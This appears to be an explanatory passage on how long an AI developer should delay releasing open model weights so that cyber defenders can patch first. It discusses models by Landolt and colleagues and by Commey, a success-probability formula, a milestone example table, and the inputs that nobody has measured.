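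The 24-week figure deserves little weight. It applies to a world with two vulnerabilities, and with only one the best head start was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of costs and chose a value for which an intermediate window came out best. Giving defenders a head start remained the best policy at the other costs they examined, but its length changed. The success rates for each step came from five simulated experts, all run on the same AI model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people would be. In the game, the developer also has no competitors and nobody leaks its model. Landolt and colleagues propose a strategy and say that they are not giving a precise duration.

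Commey does allow for attackers who find a substitute. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate of *λ* per year, and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance that defenders finish in time is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the attackers when there is no release date. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. With *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would succeed barely more often, so defenders in that position need to work faster.

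With the paper's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, the formula gives defenders a 9% chance of finishing within 14 days, 18% within 30 and 42% within 90. Z.ai and American officials have considered windows of these lengths. Even an endless window would raise the chance to only 72%. These rates are assumptions too. They imply that deployment takes nearly five months on average, which may be realistic for a hospital but is much too slow for a browser that updates itself.

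When Commey adds the other costs and benefits of release, the best window with the baseline inputs is 1.72 years, almost four times the 168 days in *The Oracle's Gambit*. This is close to the model's two-year maximum, so Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. With some other inputs, the best window is either a few days or nearly two years, and in both cases immediate release is almost as good. Because the results are so sensitive to the inputs, people can use the model to identify what they disagree about, but not to set a release date.

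### Fixed dates and finished work

All these calculations produce a number of days, but a developer could instead release the weights once defenders have finished particular tasks. Suppose that one important fix is equally likely to take 20 or 60 days to reach users. The fix is worth 100 points if it reaches them before the release and nothing otherwise. Each day of waiting again subtracts one point.

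| When the window ends | Result if the fix takes 20 days | Result if it takes 60 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 days | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| After 40 days | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| After 60 days | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| When users have the fix | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The 40-day window matches the average repair time but gives the worst result, because it is too long if the repair goes well and too short if it goes badly. Waiting until the repair is finished avoids both problems.

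Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise deliver a fix. Commey also lists events that should reopen the decision, including the release of comparable foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

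The conditions shouldn't require every organisation to install the update, because a few never will and the developer would wait forever. Under the waiting-time formula, the developer also publishes before the remaining benefit reaches zero, when it falls to *k*(*c* + *hL*), which is 20 points in the first case. A better condition would require a share of exposed systems to be updated, with the share set before the window opens.

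Fixed dates may also speed up the repair, an advantage that the table leaves out. The example assumes that the repair takes the same time whatever the developer does, but the research on disclosure suggests that vendors work faster when they face a deadline. If defenders know that the release will wait until they finish, some will put the work off, and companies that compete with the developer might even stall on purpose. The developer, by contrast, is tempted to hurry the release by choosing easy conditions or declaring hard ones met before they are.

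Combining a target date with outside confirmation addresses most of these problems. The developer can name the tasks defenders need to finish and the target date, have someone outside the company confirm that they are done, and review the decision on a later date if they aren't. This gives defenders a date to work towards without automatically releasing the weights when it passes.

### What nobody has measured

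The formula needs five numbers, and none has a good public estimate for an open-weight release.

| Input | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, the benefit of preparing | Counts of flaws found and fixed | The harm that those fixes prevented |
| *k*, how slowly it arrives | Repair and delivery times for individual flaws | The time until most exposed systems are protected |
| *c*, the daily cost of waiting | Developers' revenue | The value that users and defenders lose |
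| *h*, the daily chance of a leak | A few well-known leaks | How many shared copies stayed secret, and for how long |
| *L*, the extra harm from a leak | Accounts of particular leaks | A comparison with an orderly release |

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, and these five depend on some of them. For example, nobody knows how long capable attackers need to find a substitute, how many attackers could act only if the model were publicly released, or how much extra protection comes from letting more defenders take part.

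The gaps are large enough to change the answer. With a *k* of 20, a *c* of 1 and no extra harm from leaks, the best wait is zero if *D* is 10, 32 days if it is 100, and 78 days if it is 1,000. Two honest experts could easily disagree that much about how much harm a few weeks of patching would prevent.

They may also disagree about whose benefits and harms to count. A developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would treat a *D* of 100 as 10 and publish immediately, for the same reason that vendors patch too slowly when nobody presses them. A company that sells access to a closed model may instead be biased toward waiting too long because, as Commey points out, it keeps earning subscription revenue while the weights stay private, whether or not the delay protects anyone.

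*k* would be the easiest of the five inputs to improve. During its next notification window, a developer could record when each defender got access, when the first tested fix was ready, and what share of users had it each week. One such record would show whether the benefit arrives early and then tails off, or whether users get almost nothing until the second month.
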